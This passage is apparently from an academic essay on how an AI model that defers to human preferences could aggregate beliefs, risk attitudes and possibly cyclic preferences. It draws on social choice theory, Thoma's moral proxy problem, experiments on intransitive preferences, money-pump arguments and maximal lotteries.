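When more kinds of bets are available, even very lopsided compromises fail. Gilboa and colleagues report that Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, found it impossible to extend Harsanyi's result to people who have their own probabilities. An expected-utility agent that fully obeys the unanimity rule must adopt one person's beliefs and values and ignore everyone else's, with some exceptions, such as when people share all their beliefs or all their values.

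Mongin later called agreements like the duellists' "spurious unanimity". The men disagree about which outcome is best and about which is likely, and the two disagreements cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

They therefore apply the unanimity condition only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. They prove that an agent meets this condition if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of the people's utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the people's probabilities, with belief weights that add up to 1. If the agent gives the duellists equal utility weights and equal belief weights, it thinks each has an even chance of winning, values the duel at −4, and prefers that they go home.

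The condition applies only when people agree on probabilities, but it also constrains what the agent believes when they disagree. The proof starts from an event that everyone thinks has a probability of one half. One bet pays a good prize if the event happens and a poor one otherwise, and a second bet pays the reverse. Everyone is indifferent between these bets, so the agent must be as well, which is possible only if it also gives the event a probability of one half. Gilboa and colleagues then show that the agent's probability for any event must be a linear function of the people's probabilities for it. The condition doesn't determine the weights, so one assistant can trust Ana's forecasts more than Ben's and another can do the opposite.

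*Bayesian social aggregation* objects to this solution because people may agree on a probability only because each lacks information that another has. Suppose one of three firms will win a contract, and all three look equally likely at first. Ana then learns that firm A is out, and Ben learns that firm B is out. Each now gives firm C a probability of one half. Both would rather have $110 if C loses than $100 if C wins, and since they agree on C's probability, the restricted condition makes the assistant choose the first bet. If they had pooled their information, they would have known that C was certain to win. The assistant could have worked this out from their beliefs, because Ana gives firm A no chance and Ben gives firm B none.

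In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a different test, which counts a unanimous preference only if some single set of beliefs would justify it for everyone. They argue that tastes cannot be wrong, but that when two people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them is probably mistaken. The duel fails this test because each man would need a chance of winning above five sixths to want it, and under any single set of beliefs their chances add up to one. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society keeps several sets of probabilities, each a weighted average of the individuals' own. An agent built this way preserves the disagreement, but it is not an expected-utility agent.

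### When people differ in caution

The unanimity rule can also cause problems when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose Ana and Ben now have separate accounts, and the assistant must choose between two plans for them. The outcome of the investments depends on a fair coin flip.

| Plan | Ana, heads | Ana, tails | Ben, heads | Ben, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | $10,300 | $10,300 | $13,000 | $9,000 |
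| Plan 2 | $13,100 | $9,100 | $10,400 | $10,400 |

Ana is cautious and likes the certain sum in Plan 1. Ben is bold and likes the gamble in Plan 1. The extra $100 in Plan 2 is too little to change either preference, so both prefer Plan 1. But if the coin lands heads, Plan 1 leaves one of them with $13,000 and the other with $10,300, while Plan 2 leaves one with $13,100 and the other with $10,400. If it lands tails, the richer person under Plan 2 again has $100 more than the richer person under Plan 1, and so does the poorer person compared with the poorer person under Plan 1. So anyone who doesn't mind who gets which amount must think Plan 2 is certain to turn out better.

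The philosopher Simon Blessenohl described this kind of dilemma in *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020). *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) summarises it as a choice we sometimes have to make between an option that everyone disprefers and one that is sure to turn out worse than an alternative.

Harsanyi's theorem offers one way to resolve the conflict. If Ana's and Ben's utilities measure welfare, $10,300 is worth 0.6 to Ana and only 0.3 to Ben. Plan 1 puts the money where it does more good, so its outcome is better on both heads and tails, and there is no conflict. But this assistant will also let people's caution affect its choices even when there is no risk. If one of them is to have $10,300 and the other $9,000, it will give the larger sum to Ana just because she dislikes gambling.

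Cibinel finds this hard to accept. Someone who cares only about a patient's welfare will hope that the patient is in less pain, and will not care whether the patient likes taking risks. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) proves more generally that no way of evaluating a person's situation can be rational, respect the person's preferences, and ignore their attitude to risk when no risk is present.

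The conflict can also arise between people who are equally cautious, if they violate independence. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, gives an example based on Allais's choices, which also works with the 100 tickets from the earlier version. Suppose Ana and Ben both prefer the cautious option in the original choice and the bold one in the changed choice. Under the first plan, Ana gets the original cautious option and Ben gets the changed bold one. Under the second, Ana gets the original bold option and Ben gets the changed cautious one. Both prefer the first plan. Yet whichever ticket comes up, the two plans pay the same two amounts and can differ only in who gets which. Adding a small enough bonus to every ticket in the second plan would make that plan certain to turn out better, but both would still prefer the first.

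Some philosophers respond by giving up unanimity. People who care about equality have independent reasons to doubt it. *Assessing risky social situations* describes a change in the climate that will harm either the tropics or the far north and south, and benefit the other. Nobody's expected utility falls, because nobody knows which regions will lose, but the distribution of well-being is sure to be much worse. That argument doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, since the gap between them is the same under both plans.

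Without unanimity, the agent needs another way to decide how cautious to be. Mogensen reports a proposal by Richard Pettigrew to average people's attitudes to risk, with extra weight for the more cautious, and to apply the result to the group's total welfare. *What we together risk* (2021) uses the example of two climbers on one rope to consider a simpler rule, that when one person must choose for both, the choice should follow the more cautious of the two. Mogensen objects that we defer to people's attitudes to risk because we don't want to impose risks on them that they would refuse, and that this reason can't justify a method that sometimes overrides a preference they all share.

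Keeping unanimity makes a collective attitude to risk hard to define. Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, adds the natural requirement that a group should become more cautious when its members do. He proves that, for any given set of individual rankings of outcomes that involve no risk, the group's preferences between risky options must then always match those of one individual.

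The other response is to keep unanimity and deny that only the final distribution of welfare matters. Mogensen thinks this suits a morality based on what we can justify to each person. Ana and Ben can each complain about Plan 2 but not about Plan 1. In *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, Cibinel develops an account of such complaints as a way to resolve Blessenohl's dilemma.

In a later paper, Cibinel shows that this response has a problem. Suppose two patients have the same illness. One medicine will completely cure one of them and leave the other ill, and each is equally likely to be cured. Another is certain to cure both halfway. Both patients will prefer the first medicine if they are bold and the second if they are cautious, and a theory that respects unanimity has to rank the medicines the same way. So whether one full cure is better than two partial ones has to depend on the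 patients' attitudes to risk, even though those attitudes don't change their welfare in any outcome. Cibinel proves that any theory of this kind either fails to respect the value of welfare in some important way or gives some people's welfare priority in choices without risk because of their attitudes to risk.

In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whether we owe deference to other people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a patient has to choose between losing two years of life for certain and a 10 per cent chance of losing 18. The gamble's average loss is slightly smaller, at 1.8 years, but a cautious patient may prefer the certain loss. Suppose a doctor picks the gamble for this patient and it goes well. If the patient valued safety for its own sake, the doctor has deprived them of something, but if they were cautious only as a way of pursuing a long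 life, they got everything they wanted. In the second case, Thoma argues, the usual reasons for deferring to people's goals may not extend to their caution. Such caution may even resemble a habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces, which nobody else has to respect. Decision theorists disagree about which description fits, and Thoma suspects that people's attitudes to risk may be a mixture of both.

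### The moral proxy problem

Even a single person's caution can make the rule impossible to obey when the agent has many choices to make. Many people would take £100 rather than an even chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. If the assistant makes this choice 100 times, with independent gambles, the safe option pays £10,000 in total. The gambles pay £15,000 on average, and the chance that they pay less than £10,000 is under one in 2,000. Someone can easily prefer the safe option in each single choice and yet prefer all 100 gambles to all 100 safe sums. The assistant can't act on both preferences. This pattern, which the economist Paul Samuelson discussed in 1963, is very common and hard to reconcile with expected-utility theory.

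Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* considers cases where one person faces the single choice and another faces the series. A self-driving car or a robot nurse cannot bear moral responsibility, so it acts as a proxy for some human. That human could be the user, who would otherwise have made the decision, or a designer or regulator, who in effect makes thousands of such decisions at once. The moral proxy problem, as Thoma calls it, is the question of which of these people the machine should act for.

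One of her examples is a computer that coordinates rescues. It can send its only team to one accident and save one person for certain, or to another and have an even chance of saving three. Thoma expects that many people would choose the certain rescue, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that, even if they value each life equally. But a designer setting a policy for 100 independent emergencies of this kind is choosing between saving 100 people for certain and saving 150 on average. As with the money, the chance that the riskier policy saves fewer people is under one in 2,000, so rejecting that policy seems unreasonable.

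In another example, a self-driving car approaches a stumbling pedestrian. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, there is a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in the lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. Across 100,000 such cases, staying in the lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. The chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is only about 0.7 per cent.

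The strength of this argument depends on the odds and the number of cases. Thoma also considers a rescue with a 34 per cent chance of saving three, which is still slightly better on average than saving one for certain. Over 100 emergencies, the riskier policy would save fewer people than the safe one about 46 per cent of the time. It would take roughly 27,000 emergencies to bring this below 1 per cent. The cases also have to be independent. An assistant that invests every user's money in shares cannot count on gains and losses averaging out, because a crash would hit all the users together.

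Sometimes everyone can benefit from a common policy. If 100 cautious users each buy a different fund and agree to share the proceeds equally, they will receive $11,000 each on average. If the funds are independent, the chance that they do worse than the bond is less than one in 4,000, so each user can welcome the arrangement. But if they don't share, each still has an even chance of ending up with $9,000, however high the average is. Thoma's cases are like the one without sharing, since people can't share out the lives saved. A rule that makes all cars neutral about risk doesn't change the odds in any single encounter, and only makes the car do something that a cautious owner would reject.

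Thoma gives several reasons to side with the user. It seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only as part of a large series. Users are also closer to the harm, and may have to watch it happen and remember it. Reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, so a state or company that wants to stay neutral between them could let each user adjust the agent's attitude to risk. If the user's attitude is unknown, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends the most cautious reasonable attitude. Mogensen illustrates this with Buchak's example of an acquaintance whose injury could be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave mild pain in a pulled muscle and moderate pain in a spasm. Buchak thinks we should apply ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*,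 Thoma replies that Buchak hasn't explained why people could fault us for too much risk but not for too much caution.

On the other side, designers do settle thousands of cases at once, and to program each car as a cautious owner would like, they have to ignore deaths they can predict. If two owners use identical cars in the same way and only one ever meets a stumbling pedestrian, it also seems unfair to blame that owner for bad luck, and more sensible to hold the manufacturer responsible for the whole fleet. But the designer's view gives companies and governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and the machines will sometimes do what almost no careful person would have done in their place.

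We could also apply the unanimity rule to the people whose lives are at risk. Suppose each of a million people is equally likely to be the pedestrian or a passenger in the other car. Each person has a 3 in 10,000 chance of dying if all cars stay in their lane, and a 2 in 10,000 chance if all cars change lanes. However cautious these people are, they will all prefer the smaller chance of death, so unanimity among them supports the designer's policy. They are no longer unanimous if some always walk and others always drive, because the walkers will want cars to change lanes and the drivers will want them to stay.

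Thoma argues that developers can't avoid the choice by calling the agent a proxy for both users and designers, because they have to decide whether to evaluate single cases or the series before they can say what the agent should do. Most have already decided, without discussing it, by building agents to maximise the expected value of a fixed objective, such as the number of lives saved. This makes the agents neutral about risk, as the designer's view requires.

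## Experiments on whether human preferences are transitive and stable

If a person's strict preferences contain even one cycle, no transitive agent can obey the one-way rule. How much this matters depends on how often people have such cycles, which psychologists and economists have argued about for more than fifty years. The question is hard to settle mainly because people often answer the same question differently on different days, so their recorded choices can look cyclic even if they never had cyclic preferences.

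### Five gambles

The best-known evidence for cycles in human preferences comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He asked Harvard students to choose between two gambles at a time, each paying a single prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
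| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each prize as a number but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in the odds were hard to judge. Tversky expected some of them to ignore these differences and take the larger prize whenever two gambles were next to each other in the table. But the difference in odds between a and e is easy to see, so he expected the same students to choose e over a.

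Tversky first looked for students who behaved this way. In a preliminary session, 18 students chose three times between each pair of neighbours and three times between a and e. Eight favoured the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and the better odds when choosing between a and e. These eight returned for five weekly sessions, in which they faced each of the ten possible pairs 20 times. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and in five cases he judged the cycles too strong to be chance. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time.

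He had picked the students because they showed the pattern, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how common cycles are. Their frequency also depends on the gambles. When 36 other students took a single session, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, six when the odds were twice as far apart, and eight when the prizes were closer together.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again selected the students whose choices seemed likely to form cycles, 15 out of 36. About 31 per cent of their choices among three applicants formed a cycle, compared with the about 20 per cent he would have expected from students with transitive preferences who sometimes wavered. None of them had noticed the cycles. One student, when shown the record, said there must have been a mistake,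 but after hearing the rule that produces such cycles called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

### Ignored differences and regret

People can easily follow this rule without meaning to. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer therefore ignores any difference of three points or less and hires the more experienced candidate. Xavier scores 120 and has six years of experience, Yasmin scores 123 and has four, and Zoe scores 126 and has two. The employer prefers Xavier to Yasmin and Yasmin to Zoe, because in each pair the first has more experience. But Zoe's score is six points higher than Xavier's, so the employer prefers Zoe to Xavier.

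People can also have cyclic preferences without ignoring anything. Tversky considered a more general rule in which someone compares two options feature by feature, gives each difference a weight, and adds up the weights. If the weights are proportional to the differences, the resulting preferences are transitive. He proved that with three or more features, any other weighting produces a cycle among some options.

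Regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, applies a similar idea to risky choices. It assumes people judge an option partly by what they would miss by turning down the alternative. Suppose three funds pay different amounts in each of three equally likely states of the economy.

| Fund | Growth | Stagnation | Recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
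| B | $2,000 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| C | $1,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 |

Fund A does $1,000 better than B in growth and in stagnation, but $2,000 worse in a recession. If missing out on $2,000 feels more than twice as bad as missing out on $1,000, the investor prefers B to A. For the same reason, they prefer C to B and A to C. On this theory the cycle isn't a mistake, because the investor cares about how much they could miss out on, and that depends on which two funds they are comparing.

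As lotteries, the three funds are identical, since each pays $1,000, $2,000 or $3,000 with equal probability. A deference rule about lotteries therefore can't express the investor's preferences among them. Adding a few dollars to some of the payments makes the funds different lotteries without changing the investor's preferences, and the rule then yields a cycle. A defender of transitivity could reply that getting $1,000 after turning down $3,000 is a different outcome from getting $1,000 after turning down $2,000. This removes the cycle, but the assistant then has to know what the user turned down to identify the outcome.

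Loomes, Sugden and Chris Starmer reported the preference cycles that regret theory predicts in experiments published in 1989 and 1991. According to *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024), Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti repeated the experiments in 1993 and found that transitive preferences with random errors could explain the choices, although some of the estimated error rates were above 25 per cent. *Risky decision making* (2016) describes the earlier evidence for cycles as indecisive for much the same reason. Later tests of regret theory have mostly failed to find the cycles.

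### People who change their minds

Besides errors, changing preferences can make choices look intransitive. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who lets his adviser choose between two of three meeting places each time they meet. She always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught. This ranks the places A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays, and C, A, B on Fridays. Over a term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. By Tversky's measure her preferences are cyclic, although they are transitive on any given day. Majority voting produces the same cycle when three voters each hold a different one of these rankings.

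Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a stricter test. Any ranking of X, Y and Z can include at most two of the preferences X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. So if each of a person's choices comes from some ranking, the frequencies with which they make those three choices can't add up to more than 2. The adviser's frequencies add up to exactly 2, so she passes. Someone who chose A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, and C over A 30 per cent of the time, would have a total of 2.1 and fail.

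In Tversky's data, six of the eight students exceeded the limits of this test, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. The researchers also examined 107 sets of choices made by groups of people in earlier experiments. Four failed significantly, about as many as expected by chance. They then ran their own version of the experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets: Tversky's with larger prizes, a set with equal average payoffs, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only one student failed significantly, and did so in two of the sets.

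Someone with intransitive preferences can pass the test. A person with a fixed cycle who chose wrongly a third of the time would produce the same frequencies as the adviser. People with transitive preferences can also fail it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of someone who always prefers X to Y to Z but errs 5 per cent of the time on each neighbouring pair and 25 per cent of the time on X and Z. The total is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25, or 2.15.

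More recent studies fit models to each person's choices instead of only looking for failures. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four replications, with 116 participants in all. For about 35 per cent of them, the evidence strongly favoured a model that predicts cycles in their majority choices, and for about 23 per cent it favoured one that fails the stricter test. Models in which people weigh differences usually fitted these participants better than models in which people ignore small ones. The 116 include 26 people whom the original researchers had screened out. Without them, the first figure rises to about 46 per cent (41 of 90), but 13 of the 90 took part only because they had already shown signs of cycles.

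Whether people have cyclic preferences or merely change their minds matters a great deal for a deference rule. If an assistant asks the adviser each day where she wants to meet, it can always obey her. But if it instead pools her choices over a term and follows the majority, it can end up with cyclic preferences even though hers were never cyclic on any given day. The rule therefore has to specify when a preference counts and over what period.

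### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Cycles may be rare in experiments partly because researchers didn't know where to look. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, drew on a paradox that the mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described in 1959. Suppose a broker gets a bonus for picking whichever of two portfolios does better. Portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million otherwise. Portfolio B pays $3 million for certain. Portfolio C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million otherwise. If the payoffs are independent, A beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and C beats A five ninths of the time.

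A broker who wants the bonus should therefore choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Relying on transitivity to choose A over C would lower the chance of winning. The broker wants only the bonus, and a portfolio's chance of earning it depends on the rival portfolio, so the broker's preferences over final outcomes need not be cyclic. An assistant that deferred to the broker's preference for bonuses could be transitive.

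In their experiment, which offered no such bonus, Butler and Pogrebna asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose between lotteries with three equally likely prizes. The lotteries were arranged in 11 groups of three, and students made every choice twice. In one group, X paid £15, £15 or £3, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27, £5 or £5. The students' choices in this group formed a cycle 59 per cent of the time. The average across the ten groups designed to produce cycles was 26.5 per cent, and every student produced at least one cycle. Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the broker's, with students choosing Z over Y, Y over X, and X over Z.

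Noise explains some of this. The students gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 68 per cent of the time. If their preferences were stable and they were equally likely to err on every question, an error rate of about 20 per cent would account for the changes. A transitive person who erred that often would appear to have a cycle 16 per cent of the time, so such errors leave a good part of the 26.5 per cent unexplained. Cycles were also more common when students gave the same three answers to a group both times. This happened 366 times, and 117 of the repeated patterns were cycles.

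Changing rankings also don't easily explain the group with the most cycles. In direct choices, the students took the certain £10 over Z 35.5 per cent of the time. When they ranked all three lotteries, they put the £10 first 48.5 per cent of the time. Any ranking that puts the £10 first also puts it above Z, so the second figure can't exceed the first if the students drew on the same mix of rankings in both tasks. Either they must have had cycles, or the presence of the third lottery, X, must have changed their preferences. In 97 of the 129 cases where a student chose Z over the £10 directly, the student ranked the £10 above Z when X was included.

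These high rates may not be typical. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum has argued that a mix of changing preferences and errors could explain the Warwick choices. When 220 other undergraduates faced the four groups with the most cycles, the estimated rate of true cycles was only about 3 per cent. Some of those students also chose a certain $8 over a lottery that paid $10, $9 or $8, even though the lottery never paid less. Nearly every question offered a safer option and a riskier one, so these students may have picked the safer one out of habit, without comparing the prizes.

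### Response times

How long people take to answer also gives evidence about their preferences, because they tend to answer quickly when they strongly favour one option, and slowly and with more errors when the choice is close. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues count someone as preferring X to Y only if, for every time limit, the person chose X at least as often as Y among the answers they gave within that limit.

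This avoids the problem with the adviser because the method shows which option the person favours on average, taking strength of preference into account. Averages of numbers can't form a cycle the way majorities of rankings can. The adviser's average walking distances put the three places in a definite order, even though her majority choices don't.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, 60 people made 960 choices each, and in the other, 30 people made 200 choices each in a brain scanner. One person in the scanner chose a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425 in 65 per cent of trials, the $425 gamble over a 35 per cent chance of $450 in 90 per cent, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60 per cent. These preferences form a cycle, and the response times confirmed all three. Another person's choice frequencies showed a similar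 cycle, but the response times confirmed only two of the three preferences, so the researchers didn't count it.

The method could determine all the preferences in about 21 per cent of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54 per cent in the second. Of those possible cycles, the median participant had true cycles in 19.7 per cent in the first experiment and 9.1 per cent in the second. The most common cycles ran in the opposite direction to those of Tversky's students. People repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for slightly better odds, then gave up all the improvement in odds at once for a much larger prize.

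Alós-Ferrer and colleagues think this settles the debate, since no transitive model with noise can produce such data. Their proof assumes that response times depend only on how strongly the person favours one option at that moment. If people decide faster when looking at prizes than at odds, a quick answer needn't reflect a strong preference. Still, the method provides the best evidence so far that some cycles are real, and that they occur in ordinary choices between simple gambles.

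### How the question is put

People's preferences can also reverse when they are asked to price options instead of choosing between them. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1971) reports three experiments in which people chose between two bets and later put a price on each. One bet offered a good chance of a modest prize, and the other a smaller chance of a larger prize. People who chose the safer bet often put a higher price on the riskier one. The proposed explanation is that people start from the prize when setting a price and then adjust for the odds, which favours the bet with the larger prize. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that poor incentives or confusion caused these reversals, but the reversals persisted in their experiments.

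Suppose the user would choose an 80 per cent chance of $10 over a 20 per cent chance of $45, but values the first bet at $7 and the second at $9. Then the user prefers the second bet to $8, $8 to the first bet, and the first bet to the second. An assistant that combines the user's prices and choices will find this cycle. An assistant that asks only for prices can never find one, because it gets a single number for each option and numbers can always be ranked. Asking only for prices therefore makes the one-way rule possible to obey, but it doesn't show that the prices are closer than the choices to what the user really prefers.

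Other findings may depend on the method in the same way. In another paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues discuss evidence that a pattern closely related to Allais's choices appears when people choose between two lotteries, but hardly at all when they put a monetary value on each one.

People's preferences can also change with the wording of the options. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain and that the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72 per cent chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes, but in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under the first, and there was a one-third chance that nobody would die under the second. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first. If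 the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have changed their answer with the wording. No agent can adopt both answers, because it would have to prefer each programme to the other.

The layout of the options can affect whether preferences are transitive. Tversky compares two kinds of political campaign. In one, each candidate appears alone and covers every issue, which encourages voters to judge each candidate as a whole. In the other, the candidates debate one issue at a time, which encourages voters to compare the candidates' differences on each issue, so their preferences can form cycles. A savings assistant faces the same choice when it decides whether to describe each fund separately or to list the funds' fees, returns and risks side by side.

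The condition "if humans prefer X to Y" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies how to measure the preference, including whether people choose between options or price them, whether they see pairs or longer lists, how the question is worded, and on how many occasions they are asked. The developer can't leave this decision to the users' preferences, because finding out which method they prefer already requires a method.

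## Agents that keep a cycle and agents that remove it

Suppose a developer has decided how to measure the user's preferences and finds that they contain a cycle. The user prefers fund A to fund B, B to C, and C to A. An assistant that obeys the one-way rule must have the same cycle, so a developer who wants a transitive assistant has to override at least one of the three preferences.

### The money pump

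The usual argument against copying a cycle is that someone could exploit the agent. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a job candidate with cyclic preferences over three contracts and a dean who charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps the candidate has the first contract again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process.

A broker can do the same to an assistant that holds A, as long as a $20 fee is too small to affect its preferences between funds. A person might notice after one round, but a program that trades automatically could lose $6,000 in a hundred rounds.

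Critics reject this argument's assumption that the agent's past trades don't affect what it wants now. The forum post *A confusion about preference orderings* points out the assumption, and another post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, makes a similar objection. An assistant that kept a record of its trades could refuse to buy back any fund it had sold.

The philosopher Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that an agent can foresee the later offers and stop trading. Suppose the assistant knows that the broker will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and will leave after any refusal. It can reason backwards from the last offer. If it held B, it would pay for A. So if it holds C and accepts B, it will end up with A, which it likes less than C. It would therefore refuse B. Accepting the first offer then leaves it with C, which it prefers to A, so it pays $20 once and makes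 no more trades.

Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a different pump that works even against agents who reason backwards, because the exploiter is persistent. Critics objected that backward reasoning requires the agent to trust its future rationality even at points it could reach only by acting irrationally. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) avoid the objection by using problems in which backward reasoning always leads the agent to a move that ends the dealings.

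In a pump with that structure, the assistant holds A and will hear up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the dealings. The first is to pay $20 and keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. If it refuses all three, it keeps A for free. It would accept the third offer because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, so it would take B, which it prefers. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave it with B, and it prefers A to B even at a cost of $20. So it pays $20 to keep A, even though it could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

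An agent could escape this pump by deciding in advance to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan, as the philosopher Edward McClennen recommended. But the third offer is a choice between A and C, and on Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent that prefers C chooses it every time. An assistant that sticks to the plan therefore breaks the deference rule at the third offer. An assistant that only reasons backwards obeys the rule but loses the $20.

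Gustafsson has also argued that exploitation only makes the problem vivid. Whichever of A, B and C an agent with this cycle picks, it will prefer another option, even if nobody offers any trades. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, replies that critics can raise parallel objections to this version. Still, the assistant has to put the savings somewhere, and its preferences don't determine which of the three funds to buy.

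### Majority cycles

An agent can also inherit a cycle from a majority, even if each person's preferences are transitive. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three people rank colours red, blue, green; green, red, blue; and blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red.

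An assistant that defers to this majority can't treat the cycle as a mistake to correct, because no one has made a mistake. There is no Condorcet winner, an option that a majority prefers to each of the others.

### Utility for pairs of lotteries

Expected-utility theory gives each lottery a number, and numbers can't form a cycle. In 1982 Fishburn proposed a theory that gives a number to each pair of lotteries instead. The number φ(p, q) is positive if the person prefers p to q, negative if they prefer q to p, and zero if they prefer neither. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, set out its two properties:

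- It is skew-symmetric: φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p). If p beats q by 0.2, then q loses to p by 0.2.
- It is bilinear. To compare two lotteries, draw an outcome from each independently and take the average value of φ, so φ(p, q) = Σ p(a)q(b)φ(a, b), where the sum covers every pair of outcomes a and b.

Expected utility is the special case in which φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). The three values of φ around any cycle then add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, though they can be without this restriction. Brandl and Brandt note that the theory coincides with regret theory for lotteries that are independent of each other.

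Suppose the user's preferences over the three funds have these values, with each row showing how a fund does against the others:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| B | −0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

For every fund, there is another that the user prefers. But if the assistant may also choose lotteries over the funds, there is always at least one lottery such that the user prefers no other lottery to it. Economists call this a maximal lottery.

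The proof treats the choice as a game in which one player picks a lottery p and the other picks a lottery q. The first player scores φ(p, q) and the second scores −φ(p, q). Von Neumann's minimax theorem (1928) implies that the game has a value v, meaning that the first player has a lottery that guarantees a score of at least v, and the second has one that holds the first player's score to at most v. Because φ is skew-symmetric, the two players are in the same position and can guarantee the same score. The first can guarantee v and the second −v, so v = −v and v must be zero. The lottery p that guarantees v for the first player therefore satisfies φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q, which means that the user prefers no q to p.

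In the example, the maximal lottery gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. We can check it against each fund:

- Against A: 1/2 × (−0.2) + 1/6 × 0.6 = −0.1 + 0.1 = 0.
- Against B: 1/3 × 0.2 + 1/6 × (−0.4) = 1/15 − 1/15 = 0.
- Against C: 1/3 × (−0.6) + 1/2 × 0.4 = −0.2 + 0.2 = 0.

Since φ is bilinear, a lottery that ties with every fund also ties with every mixture of funds. When three options form a cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the highest probability because C beats A by the largest margin.

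Only the ratios between the margins matter, so halving them all gives the same maximal lottery. When φ describes a group, φ(A, B) is the share of people who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. Margins of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would then need majorities of 60, 70 and 80 per cent, which add up to more than the 200 per cent limit for people with transitive rankings. Halving the margins gives majorities of 55, 60 and 65 per cent, which stay within the limit.

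Sometimes a group can carry out the mixture without using chance. Brandl and Brandt imagine 100 delegates dividing a national budget, with four proposals to consider. Majorities prefer A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10 and C to A by 10. D beats only B. The best mixture is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, which means spending 25 per cent of the budget on education, 26.7 per cent on transport, 30 per cent on health and 18.3 per cent on the military.

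### What survives without transitivity

Brandl and Brandt prove that a function of this kind represents a person's preferences if and only if those preferences are continuous, convex and symmetric. Continuity means that small changes to a lottery don't overturn a strict preference. Convexity means that someone who prefers both p and q to r also prefers any mixture of p and q to r. Symmetry concerns how the sets of lotteries between which the person is indifferent line up with each other. The theory also treats any lack of preference as indifference, so it doesn't allow preferential gaps.

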